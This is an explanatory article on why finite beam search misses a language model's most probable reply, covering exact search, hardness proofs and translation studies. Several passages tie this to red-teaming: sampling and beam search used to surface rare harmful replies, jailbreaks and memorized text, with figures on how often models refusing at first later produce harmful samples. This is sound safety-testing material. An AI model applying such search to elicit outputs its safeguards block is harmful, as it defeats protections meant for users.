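# Beam search and the most probable sequence: why a finite beam misses it, and what that means for finding jailbreaks and hidden behavior

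## How language models score text and how beam search works

Beam search is a method for finding high-probability text under a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. It builds a reply from left to right, keeping only a small, fixed number of the most probable partial replies at each step. For years it was the standard way to get output from translation and summarization systems. Safety testers also use it to search for harmful replies that a model rarely gives, memorized training text, and prompts that get past a model's refusals.

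Missing the mode, the single most probable complete reply, is a different problem from producing worse text with a wider beam. A computer could detect a missed mode from probabilities alone, but judging the text takes human readers or a quality metric. The term "beam search curse" refers only to the loss of quality. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018) coined it for the drop in translation quality that researchers kept seeing once the beam held more than 5 or 10 partial translations. A wider beam misses the mode less often, even when the text gets worse.

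### Tokens and the score of a reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. One special token marks the end of the text. Given everything so far (the prompt plus whatever part of the reply already exists), the model computes one number per token, called a logit. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

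P(token v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every possible reply. Unless someone has altered these probabilities, a model could therefore give any harmful reply, and the useful question is how probable that reply is.

The probability of a whole reply follows from the chain rule of probability. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the reply y, with the end token last. Then

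P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt asks whether a shop opens on Sundays, and the reply consists of the three tokens "No", "." and the end token. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.6, the full stop 0.5 after that, and the end token 0.9 after both, the reply has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27.

In practice programs add logarithms, because a product of several hundred small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately:

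log P(y|x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For the shop reply, the sum in natural logarithms is −0.51 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −1.31, which is the logarithm of 0.27. This sum is the reply's score. Every term is negative, so the score of a partial reply can only fall as the reply gets longer.

### The mode, and why nobody can find it by listing

The mode is the reply ŷ = argmax P(y|x), where "argmax" means "the y that makes this largest". Finding it by scoring every possible reply is infeasible because there are too many. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) illustrate this in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is common in translation, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible outputs of 20 tokens, compared with roughly 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Twenty tokens make one ordinary sentence, and a chatbot's reply often runs to hundreds of tokens.

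The most probable reply can still be very unlikely. Suppose a model gives the best token probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps. The reply made of those tokens has probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. This may be the most probable reply, but a user who asked the same question repeatedly would almost never see it.

### Sampling

A model outputs a table of probabilities, and a rule called the decoding scheme turns that table into text.

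Plain sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws the end token. It therefore produces each complete reply with exactly the probability that the chain rule gives it. Aboulalaâ calls this the correct choice for studying the model's distribution itself. But it can produce poor text because it sometimes draws implausible tokens. If these together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token reply will almost certainly include at least one, and the model has to continue from there.

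Developers therefore adjust the probabilities before the draw:

- Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. Below 1 it favors the leading tokens, above 1 it evens things out. Three tokens at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5.
- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the others and rescales what remains so that it adds up to one. The k is fixed, which fits badly with text: after "The capital of France is" one token is plausible, after "The story begins with" thousands are.
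- Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 to 0.95. The set shrinks where the model is confident and grows where it is not. According to Aboulalaâ it is the default in the chat systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually together with a temperature.

Temperature leaves every token possible, but top-k and top-p set the probability of discarded tokens to zero. A reply that has one of those tokens at that point can no longer occur. Whether a deployed chatbot can produce a given reply therefore depends on the decoding scheme as well as the model.

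### From greedy decoding to beam search

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, with no random sampling. It takes little computation, but it can miss the most probable sequence because the best token now can lead to poor options later. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) gives a small example with a vocabulary of a, b, c and an end token. Greedy decoding produces a, b, c, end, with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. Choosing c as the second token, although its probability there is only 0.3 against 0.4 for b, allows a more probable third token. The resulting sequence a, c, b, end has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054.

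Beam search guards against this by keeping several partial replies alive. Their number is the beam width, B. The procedure starts from an empty reply and repeats four operations:

1. Expand: append every token in the vocabulary to every unfinished partial reply. With V tokens this gives up to B × V candidates.
2. Score: add the new token's log-probability to the score that the partial reply already had.
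3. Keep the B candidates with the highest scores and throw the others away for good.
4. Stop if the stopping rule allows it, and return the finished reply with the best score. Otherwise go back to expanding.

With B = 1, beam search is greedy decoding. With no limit on B, it would be exhaustive search, which is infeasible. For a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and replies of length 10, Zhang and colleagues count 10⁵ evaluations for greedy decoding and 10⁴⁰ for exhaustive search. A beam of 5 needs at most 5 × 10⁵, five times as many as greedy decoding.

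The textbook lists no probabilities for replies that begin with b or c, so to run a beam of width 2 on its example, we assume that none of these replies scores above 0.15 after two tokens.

| Step | Best candidates after expanding | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a 0.5; b 0.2; c 0.2; end 0.1 | a, and b (tied with c) |
| 2 | a b 0.20; a c 0.15; a end 0.10 | a b, a c |
| 3 | a c b 0.09; a b c 0.08 | a c b, a b c |
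| 4 | a c b end 0.054; a b c end 0.048 | both, and both have ended |

The search returns a, c, b, end, which greedy decoding missed. That reply ranked second at step 2, and the beam's extra slot let the search keep it.

Yet the winner is not the mode. In the table, the end token has probability 0.1 at step 1, so the empty reply has probability 0.1, almost twice that of the winner. The reply *a* alone also has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The beam dropped both because, when it compared them, some longer, unfinished replies still had higher scores. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) state in *Best-First Beam Search* that beam search has no formal guarantee of finding the highest-scoring sequence. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens* that it usually finds a more probable sequence than greedy decoding does.

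The name "beam search" also covers several algorithms, which differ in how they handle finished replies and when they stop. Stahlberg and Byrne's version stops as soon as the top-scoring candidate in the beam ends with the end token. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) describes two others. The first, which much of the research literature assumes, keeps finished replies in the beam, where they compete with unfinished ones, and stops when all B have ended. The second, used by popular libraries such as Hugging Face Transformers, sets finished replies aside as they appear, stops once it has B of them, and discards any that are still unfinished.

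These details change results. Kasai and colleagues scored machine summaries of news articles by their overlap with human-written ones. The library version of beam search scored 34.4, while the version from the literature scored 33.1, below greedy decoding at 34.3. A reader therefore needs to know more than the beam width to repeat a search.

Many systems also rank candidates by something other than plain log-probability. They usually use length normalization, which divides the log-probability by the reply's length or a power of it, to reduce the penalty on long replies for having more negative terms. This often improves translation. But a search that ranks by a normalized score is no longer a search for the mode, so it hasn't failed if it misses the mode.

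Aboulalaâ describes beam search as largely abandoned for conversation and creative writing as of 2026, but still well suited to tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output. A tester who runs beam search on a chat model is therefore examining the model's distribution rather than reproducing what users see.

### Jailbreaks, judges and the case for searching

Red-teaming is an organized search for a system's weaknesses by people assigned to find them. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in AI this often means looking for inputs that cause undesirable behavior. Elicitation is broader. It means getting a model to show behavior or knowledge that ordinary use does not reveal, including harmless things such as a skill the model seldom displays.

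A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. In the formal definition from *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, an attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into another prompt, for instance by rewording it or placing it in a story. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's reply fulfills the intent of the original request.

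A judge is a model or a rule that takes a reply and returns "harmful" or "not harmful". In the definition from *SoK*, the judge receives the reply and the original request, but not the transformed prompt, whose wording may hide what the attacker wanted. Early judges searched for keywords, a method that *JailMeter* (2026) calls too simplistic. The mainstream approach now is to use another language model as the judge.

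*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a safety test misses when it takes only one reply to each harmful request. The study tested five small open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and took one greedy reply and 10,000 samples at temperature 1 for each request. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy reply to 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 samples was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

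The judge's mistakes matter more at that scale. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would raise about one false alarm per request, so the higher figures depend on the judge's accuracy. Still, the direction of the result is what we would expect from the probabilities. Greedy decoding follows a single path through the distribution and produces the same reply every time, so repeating it adds nothing.

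It is less clear how many replies are enough. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) drew at most five samples per prompt and found that about three revealed most of the harmful behavior they could observe within that limit. Angell and colleagues report requests for which a harmful reply appears only after 10,000 samples or more.

Sampling is a slow way to find a rare reply. A particular reply with probability p takes about 1/p draws on average, so a one-in-a-million reply takes about a million. A search that uses the model's probabilities to choose where to look might find it with far less computation, and beam search is the obvious candidate.

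## Why a finite beam misses the most probable sequence

A search error occurs when the search returns an output less probable than the mode, which is the most probable complete output under the model. Stahlberg and Byrne count search errors this way, so even an excellent translation counts as one if a worse translation is more probable under the model.

Beam search makes these errors because it never returns to a partial reply it has dropped. It can return the mode only if every prefix of the mode (its first token, its first two tokens, and so on) ranks among the best B candidates at its step.

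Consider a model whose replies consist of a first token and an ending, and a beam of width 2:

| First token | Probability | Endings | Best complete reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | five, at 0.2 each | 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| b | 0.35 | five, at 0.2 each | 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07 |
| c | 0.25 | one at 0.9, the rest negligible | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 |

At the first step the beam keeps a and b and drops c. At the second step the most probable sequence it can find is a followed by any one of its endings, with probability 0.08. The mode begins with c and is almost three times as probable.

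The score of a prefix is the total probability of the replies that begin with it. Token a leads at the first step with 0.40, but that probability is split among five replies, while nearly all of c's 0.25 belongs to one. The beam ranks prefixes by these totals, but the mode is the most probable single reply, and its prefix can have a lower total than the prefixes of less probable replies.

A beam of width 3 would find the mode here. But for any fixed width, adding enough first tokens like a and b would make the beam miss it. In a long reply, the beam finds the mode only if the mode's prefix ranks high enough to be kept at each of hundreds of steps.

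### Short replies and the end token

Length causes search errors too, as when the beam dropped the empty reply in the textbook example. Now suppose the end token, and therefore the empty reply, has a probability of only 0.001 at the first step. If ten other first tokens are more probable, a beam of width 10 drops the empty reply at that step. If the search then returns a 20-token reply with an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.7 per token, that reply has probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, which is less than the empty reply's 0.001.

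The beam compared the two replies after one token, when the long reply's lead was largest. Its prefix then had a probability of about 0.7, some 700 times that of the empty reply. After 19 tokens the prefix was still at 0.0011. Only the last token took it below 0.001, long after the beam had dropped the empty reply. Stahlberg and Byrne note that beam search never compares partial outputs of different lengths, which they name as one of the main sources of search errors.

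This error is easy to fix. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out that a program can append the end token to every partial reply the beam considers, and so collect a complete reply from each slot at each step. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced the end token's probability. Even a beam of width 1 would then find the empty reply whenever that is the mode. This doesn't fix the first example, because once the beam has dropped c, the model never computes what could follow it.

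The remedy depends on scoring unlikely end tokens, so some programs would need a small change to use it. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) defines beam search so that a beam of width k extends each partial reply only by its k most probable tokens, which means an end token outside the top k never becomes a candidate. This shortcut doesn't change the result of ordinary beam search, because k more probable extensions of the same partial reply would rank above any token it skips.

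### What a beam of a given width guarantees

Beam search is not guaranteed to find the most probable sequence, but it has a weaker guarantee that depends on the beam width. Suppose a complete reply y has probability p. Each prefix of y has probability at least p, because adding a token never raises the probability.

None of the candidates that the search compares at one step is the beginning of another, so no reply can start with two of them. They are therefore disjoint events, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. This means at most 1/p of them can have probability p or more. A beam of width at least 1/p keeps all of these, including the prefix of y, at every step, so the reply it returns is at least as probable as y.

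*Computing the Most Probable String with a Probabilistic Finite State Machine* (de la Higuera and Oncina, 2013) uses the same count for an older and simpler kind of text model. The count gives a beam width of 1,000 for the empty reply, which has probability 0.001. The mode has probability 0.225, so 1/p is 4.4 and a beam of width 5 is certain to find it.

The guarantee also depends on the stopping rule. It holds if the search stops when its top candidate is complete, as in Stahlberg and Byrne's version, or when all B candidates have ended. It fails for the library version that Kasai and colleagues describe, which stops once B replies have finished. Suppose token a has probability 0.9 and the end token 0.06 at each of the first two steps, and the end token has probability 0.99 after "a a". The reply "a a" then has probability 0.80. A library search of width 2 finishes the empty reply (0.06)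 at the first step and the reply "a" (0.054) at the second. With two replies finished, it stops and returns the empty one.

#### Compared with sampling

Sampling comes close to the same guarantee. Each random draw is y with probability p, so M draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. Getting that below 5% takes about ln(20)/p draws, or roughly 3/p. A draw takes about as much computation as one slot in the beam, because the model processes one token per step for each. Finding y with 95% probability by sampling therefore takes about three times as much computation as guaranteeing it with a beam of 1/p slots.

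No better general guarantee is possible for beam search. For example, a model might have 100 equally probable first tokens, where 99 of them each split evenly into 1,000 endings and the last leads to a single ending with probability 0.99. The reply with that ending is the mode, with probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A beam of width 99 must drop one of the tied tokens, and if it drops the one that leads to the mode, it returns a reply with probability 0.00001. Running it again gives the same result, whereas 99 random draws include the mode 63% of the time. In the worst case, a beam has no real advantage over sampling, and a beam that is slightly too narrow can do worse.

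*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the guarantee for a search for memorized training text. By its lemma, a partial reply survives a step if its probability exceeds 1/(B + 1). If it were dropped, B other candidates would be at least as probable, and their probabilities and its own would add up to more than 1. Since widths are whole numbers, this is the same condition as above with 1/p rounded down. At the paper's width of 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

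At this floor, sampling needs about 63 draws to see the reply once with 95% confidence. A beam of width 20 takes as much computation as 20 draws, so its advantage is again a factor of about three, though they write that it "dominates" sampling even here. For a prompt and a reply of 50 tokens each, by their count, the beam processes 1,030 tokens and 63 draws process 3,137. They also credit the beam with giving the reply's exact probability, but anyone with enough access to run the beam can compute that for a sampled reply too, by multiplying its token probabilities.

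For most of the text that Cooper and colleagues count as extractable, no single version has a probability above the 4.8% floor. They offer no comparable guarantee below the floor, but they explain why a beam should still do well there. A 50-token reply with probability 0.001 has a geometric mean probability of 0.87 per token. At most nine of its tokens can have probability 0.5 or less, because ten would bring the reply's probability below 0.001. The other tokens, at least 41 of them, each have a probability above 0.5 and so are the model's first choice. Such a reply will usually keep a high rank, although one weak token near the start can be enough for the beam to drop it. In the example with a, b and c, the mode's only weak token was its first.

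When a reply does keep its rank, beam search can find it with far less computation than sampling. The earlier reply of 100 top-ranked tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Greedy decoding produces it in a single pass, while sampling needs about 113,000 draws to see it with 95% confidence. The counting argument can't settle whether a real model is closer to this case or to the one with 100 tied tokens, so that has to be measured.

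### Exact search

To know that a beam has made a search error, someone has to find the mode by other means. Listing every reply is hopeless, but Stahlberg and Byrne showed that a program can find the mode without doing so. Their method is a depth-first search, which follows one partial reply as far as is worthwhile before it turns to the next:

1. Run an ordinary beam search and record the probability of the reply it returns. This is the best so far.
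2. Starting from the empty prefix, add one token, trying the end token before any other.
3. If the result is less probable than the best so far, discard it together with everything that begins with it, and try the next token.
4. If the result is complete and beats the best so far, record it as the new best. If it is incomplete, extend it in the same way.

When nothing remains to extend, the best so far is the mode.

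The method is valid because a reply's score only falls as the reply gets longer. So if a prefix scores lower than a complete reply the search has already found, every continuation of that prefix will too.

In the example with a, b and c, the beam supplies a starting value of 0.08. The search extends a and finds nothing better, then extends b and discards all five endings, each at 0.07. Then it extends c, which the beam had dropped, and finds the reply at 0.225. This takes four calls to the model (one for the empty prefix and one for each first token) and identifies the mode with certainty.

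Trying the end token first often gives the search a good complete reply early, which lets it discard more prefixes. *Making the Most of your Model* gives the example of a search that has found a complete translation with probability 1/5,000. By the counting argument, at most 5,000 prefixes of any length can still be worth extending. Extending them is a lot of work, but far less than checking all 10⁹⁰ possible outputs of 20 tokens.

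#### What it costs

In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022), Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar counted the calls to the model that exact search makes. They trained translation models with 121 million parameters for four language directions, and a similar model that corrects grammatical errors. For about half of the sentences in translation, exact search found the most probable translation and proved that no other was more probable within 1,000 calls. Some sentences took 100,000 calls or more, but none took a million. A beam of width 10 makes 300 calls to produce 30 tokens.

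Grammar correction was much easier, and nearly every sentence was finished within 1,000 calls. A sentence usually has few good corrections but many good translations, so a translation model spreads its probability over more outputs. Longer sentences and sentences that human translators had translated in more varied ways took more calls for the same reason.

Finding more than the single most probable output takes more computation. Stahlberg and colleagues also searched for the 100 most probable outputs, so the search could discard a prefix only when its probability fell below that of the hundredth-best complete output found so far. Within a million calls, they could guarantee the full list for around 90% of the German–English sentences.

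Exact search also works on larger models. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) applied it to 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA, which were more than 20 times the size of the study's translation and story-writing models. At that size, the search fit in memory only with a new way of storing intermediate results.

The search can discard very little if even the most probable complete reply (the mode) has a low probability. A mode of 300 tokens that averages 0.9 per token has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the search may have to keep up to about 50 trillion prefixes of each length. De la Higuera and Oncina's exact algorithm has the same limit, because its running time grows polynomially with 1/p, where p is the mode's probability. In their experiments it worked for modes with probabilities down to about one in a million. They estimated that the most probable ten-word string in a typical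 language model of the time had a probability of around 10⁻³⁰. Current models concentrate their probability far more, but their replies are also far longer.

Excluding short replies has a similar effect. When Stahlberg and Byrne required a minimum length, the search could no longer compare candidates against the empty translation early on, and it slowed down sharply. They gave up on any sentence that took more than a day on one processor, so their results cover 73.0% of the test sentences with a minimum length and 48.3% with an exact length. Exact search is fast when some short reply is fairly probable, and that short reply may well be the mode it returns.

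#### Variants

Length normalization breaks the rule for discarding prefixes, because a normalized score can rise as the reply grows, so a prefix that is behind now might still win. Stahlberg and Byrne therefore search for the best output of each length separately, with a separate bound for each length. Dividing by the length doesn't change the ranking of outputs that have the same length, so the program can normalize the best output of each length afterwards and compare them.

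A decoding scheme that removes tokens can also change which reply is most probable. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) runs exact search on the distribution left after top-p truncation. That truncation will usually remove an empty reply with probability 0.001, so the search can return a different reply from the one that is most probable under the full model. A tester who reports a search error therefore has to specify which distribution the search was supposed to cover.

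Another option is to extend the most probable unfinished prefix first, whatever its length. *BEAVER* (2025) uses this order to bound the total probability of replies that meet some condition. The bounds start at 0 and 1, and the program can update them each time it extends a prefix or completes and checks a reply. They are correct whenever it stops, so an unfinished run still gives a usable result, whereas an unfinished depth-first search gives only the best reply so far. The drawback is that the program has to store every unresolved prefix in memory.

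Meister and colleagues use a similar search order within beam search, which makes it up to ten times faster. Their method returns the same reply as ordinary beam search, so it makes the same search errors.

### How hard the problem is in theory

Several proofs indicate that no algorithm can find the mode quickly for every model. Most of these proofs show that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for a huge class of other problems, including some that people have tried to solve efficiently for decades. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

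*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studies recurrent networks, the kind of language model that preceded the transformer. It proves that whether a network gives any string a probability above a given number c is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every network. The proof builds a network that imitates an arbitrary computer program and gives some string a probability above 0.12 only if that program eventually halts. A general test for such strings would therefore also be a general test for halting, which cannot exist.

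The problem becomes solvable if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1. A program can then list strings one after another and add up their probabilities. It answers "yes" when it finds a string with probability above c, and "no" when the total passes 1 − c, because too little probability remains for another string to exceed c. The program always stops, but it may take very long, since no computable function of the network's size limits how long the best string can be. If the string is limited to polynomial length, Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. Even getting arbitrarily close to the best probability is infeasible unless P = NP, which would mean that all of those puzzles have fast solutions.

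*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) extends the hardness result to any class of models whose next-token probabilities are quick to compute, provided the class is broad enough to include the paper's construction. The proof uses a model built from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. The model first writes m random bits, one for each variable. If the bits make the formula true, the reply ends there. Otherwise, the model adds one more token, chosen at random from two, and then ends the reply. Each reply that satisfies the formula has probability 2⁻ᵐ, and every other reply has half that. Finding the most probable reply therefore shows whether the formula has a solution, and deciding that is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

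The mode in this construction has probability 2⁻ᵐ, so with m = 100 variables the counting argument would require a beam of width 2¹⁰⁰. This fits with the amount of computation exact search takes in practice. The problem is hard when the mode's probability shrinks exponentially with length, but manageable when the mode is fairly probable.

Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on an unproven assumption about NP-hard problems. They assume that the decoder can query the model for next-token probabilities but can't inspect how it computes them. If every token is equally probable after every prefix, the decoder has to query essentially every prefix to rule out an exception. The number of queries therefore grows exponentially with sequence length, for both deterministic and randomized decoders.

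For transformers in particular, the known results concern neighboring problems:

- *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that it is NP-complete to find the most probable way of splitting a given string into tokens.
- *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) asks whether a transformer that classifies text accepts any input at all. This is undecidable in general, and decidable but hard once the input has a maximum length.
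- *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to find a prompt that makes a transformer fit a given set of outputs, which is closer to the search for a jailbreak than to the search for a reply.

Pachet and Roy's theorem applies to a transformer's most probable sequence if a transformer of reasonable size can carry out their construction. That seems likely, since checking a formula is a simple computation, but they don't prove it.

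These are all worst-case results, and the search may be much easier for an ordinary model on an ordinary prompt. The version most relevant to a safety tester, which Pachet and Roy prove NP-complete, is deciding whether any reply of length n has a probability of at least τ. Finding one such reply settles the question, but showing that none exists requires ruling out every reply of that length, which the counting argument limits to about n/τ calls to the model. For replies of 50 tokens, the limit is a feasible 50,000 calls when τ is 0.001, but 50 billion when τ is one in a billion.

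## How often beam search misses, measured against exact search

Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to count search errors rather than estimate them. They had a Transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, translate 2,169 English sentences from news articles into German. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. BLEU also penalizes output that is too short overall.

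| Search | Missed the mode | Returned an empty translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of width 10 | 57.7% | 0.0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0.0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Exact search, the only method that made no search errors, therefore produced by far the worst output.

With the beam widened to 100, the search took ten times as long and still missed the mode for 53.6% of the sentences. By the counting argument in the previous section, a beam that wide always finds any mode with a probability of 1% or more. So every mode it missed had a probability below 1% and would rarely have appeared among translations sampled from this model.

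### Most of the missed modes were empty

Beam search with width 10 never returned an empty translation, so it missed the mode on the 51.8% of sentences where the mode was empty. These sentences account for nine tenths of its errors. The remaining errors were on 5.9% of the test set, or about 128 sentences, where the mode was a non-empty translation and beam search returned a different one.

The 57.7% figure therefore combines two very different rates. The beam missed every empty mode, but when the mode contained words, it missed 12% and greedy decoding missed 45%. A beam of width 10 is therefore a fairly good search for sentences whose mode contains words, and much better than greedy decoding.

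The remedy from the previous section, which collects a complete reply from every slot at every step, would have found all the empty modes with little extra computation. The beam would then have missed at most 5.9% of the modes, but its translations would have been nearly as useless as those from exact search.

Stahlberg and Byrne found the same problem in three stronger or older systems they had built for a translation competition. We calculated the last column below from their figures. Its values for the competition systems are minimums, because we assumed that beam search never returned an empty translation in those systems either.

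| Model | BLEU, width 10 | Missed the mode, width 10 | Mode is empty | Missed, where the mode has words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent) | 28.6 | 58.4% | 47.7% | 20% |
| SliceNet (convolutional) | 28.8 | 46.0% | 41.2% | 8% |
| Transformer, base size | 30.3 | 57.7% | 51.8% | 12% |
| Transformer, large | 31.7 | 32.1% | 25.8% | 8% |

The large Transformer has the lowest overall error rate, about 26 percentage points below the base model. Nearly all of that difference arises because its most probable output is empty less often. An overall error rate can therefore depend more on the probability a model gives the end token than on how well beam search works.

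The most probable translation was empty for almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens, and beam search errors also became more common with length. Each token lowers a translation's probability, so a long translation can end up less probable than an empty one, even when the empty one is improbable.

### How much a miss costs

An error rate counts every miss equally, whether the beam returned a translation almost as probable as the mode and just as good, or one that is far worse. Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations of particular lengths to find out how much the beam lost for reasons other than its preference for longer output.

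The model favored short translations in general, and the empty one was the extreme case, so forbidding empty translations was not enough. When translations had to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable ones were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length.

They then made exact search return the most probable translation with exactly as many tokens as the beam's own output. Both scored 37.0 BLEU, so at a given length, the beam's search errors didn't lower BLEU. They don't report how often the two translations were identical, so the beam may still have missed the most probable translation of that length many times. The equal scores only mean that the more probable translations were no better on average.

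BLEU rose to 37.9 when exact search had to match the length of the human translation. That length wouldn't be available to a real system, and there was no beam search run with the same constraint, so the gain can't be credited to exact search.

In a related test, scores were normalized for length so that they no longer favored short output. Exact search for the best normalized score reached a BLEU of 36.4, almost the same as the 36.3 for beams of width 10 and 30.

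These comparisons cover only the 48.3% of test sentences for which the length-restricted search finished in time. These sentences were easier to translate, which is why the beam scores 37.0 on them and 30.3 on the full set. Exact search without the length restriction scored 27.2 on them but only 2.1 on the full set, so the problem with short modes was much milder here. It's unknown how well the beam finds the best full-length translation of the harder sentences. Still, these results suggest that the mode is a worse translation than the beam's output mostly because it is too short.

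### Narrow beams do find probable text

A year earlier, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, had concluded that beam search works remarkably well. They had no exact search, so they compared the beam with random sampling. For each sentence in an English–French validation set, they drew 10,000 translations from the model. The distinct translations together covered 24.9% of the model's total probability. The 5 translations from a beam of width 5 covered 14.6%, and the 200 from a beam of width 200 covered 22.4%.

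The beam's advantage is smaller when both methods produce the same number of translations. With 200 translations for each of 500 test sentences, beam search covered 11.1% of the probability and sampling covered 6.7%. The narrow beam covered 4.7% with 5 translations.

The narrow beam's translations were also very probable token by token, with only 20% of tokens having a probability below 0.7. The model gave much lower probabilities to human translations of the same sentences, although three professional translators rated its French about as highly as the human version. They preferred the model's translation in 46.4% of comparisons and the human one in 42.0%.

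Ott and colleagues could find that beam search works remarkably well, even though it misses the mode for over half of the sentences, because an empty mode hardly affects their measures. If the empty translation were the mode with a probability of 0.001, finding it would raise the beam's coverage by a tenth of a percentage point. It would also look like a terrible translation on their second measure, average probability per token, which would be 0.001 because the empty translation consists of the end token alone. Their beam also ranked its candidates by length-normalized score, which would have put the empty translation near the bottom.

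The two results are therefore compatible. A narrow beam finds translations that hold an unusually large share of the model's probability, but it often misses the single most probable one. This is good enough for someone who wants a typical high-probability translation, but it can't prove that no translation is more probable than some value.

### A task with one right answer

Neural language models can avoid empty modes and frequent search errors, as they do in word inflection. In this task, a model receives the dictionary form of a word and a grammatical description, and writes the inflected form one character at a time. Given the German *Bruder* ("brother") and "genitive plural", it should write *Brüder*. Nearly every input has only one correct answer.

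In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) ran exact search on two inflection models in 90 languages. One was a Transformer and the other an older design, a hidden Markov model with neural components.

| Model | Greedy missed the mode | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 200 | Mode is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.68% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
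| Hidden Markov model | 6.20% | 2.33% | 0.001% | 0.0% | 2.03% |

For the Transformer, greedy decoding found the most probable sequence more than 99% of the time, and a beam of width 10 found it every time. The most probable sequence was never empty.

In this study, the Transformer's greedy output was on average only about 0.2% less probable than the most probable output (the mode), with average log-probabilities of −0.619 and −0.617. The hidden Markov model's greedy output was about 24% less probable than its mode, and a beam of width 10 reduced the gap to about 9%. The search errors had little effect on accuracy. The Transformer inflected 90.34% of words correctly with greedy decoding and 90.37% with exact search. The hidden Markov model did slightly worse with exact search, at 85.60% against 86.03%.

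The counting argument explains why the search was so easy. An average log-probability of −0.617 corresponds to a probability of about 0.54, and even a beam of width 2 must find a mode with a probability above one half. The empty string had an average log-probability of −6.56, or a probability of about 0.0014, so it was hundreds of times less probable than the mode.

Forster and colleagues see two possible reasons why translation is different. Translation allows many correct outputs, so each may have a low probability. Translation models may also have too little training data for such a large space of outputs. The results from their hidden Markov model give some support to the second reason. Its mode was empty for 8.65% of words in languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples, and for almost none in languages with 10,000 or more. In Zarma, a West African language with 56 training examples,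 its mode was empty for 81.25% of the test words. But the Transformer had no empty modes even in languages with little data, and they conclude that their results can't settle the question.

They also tested a German–English translation Transformer. Beam search missed the mode for 63.1% of sentences with the narrowest beam, 44.3% at width 100, and 6.4% with the widest beam they tried. We would expect the rate to fall slowly and then sharply like this if many modes begin with the same kind of improbable first token, such as the end token, because the beam misses them all until it is wide enough to keep that token.

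### How many outputs are acceptable

Stahlberg and colleagues tested the first explanation more directly by comparing their translation models with their grammar-correction model. The models all have the same architecture, but a sentence has far more acceptable translations than acceptable corrections.

Even with a beam width of 500, translation missed the mode for more than 20% of the sentences in every language pair, while grammar correction had no search errors at any width above 10. English–German, the direction Stahlberg and Byrne had studied, had the most errors of the four translation directions.

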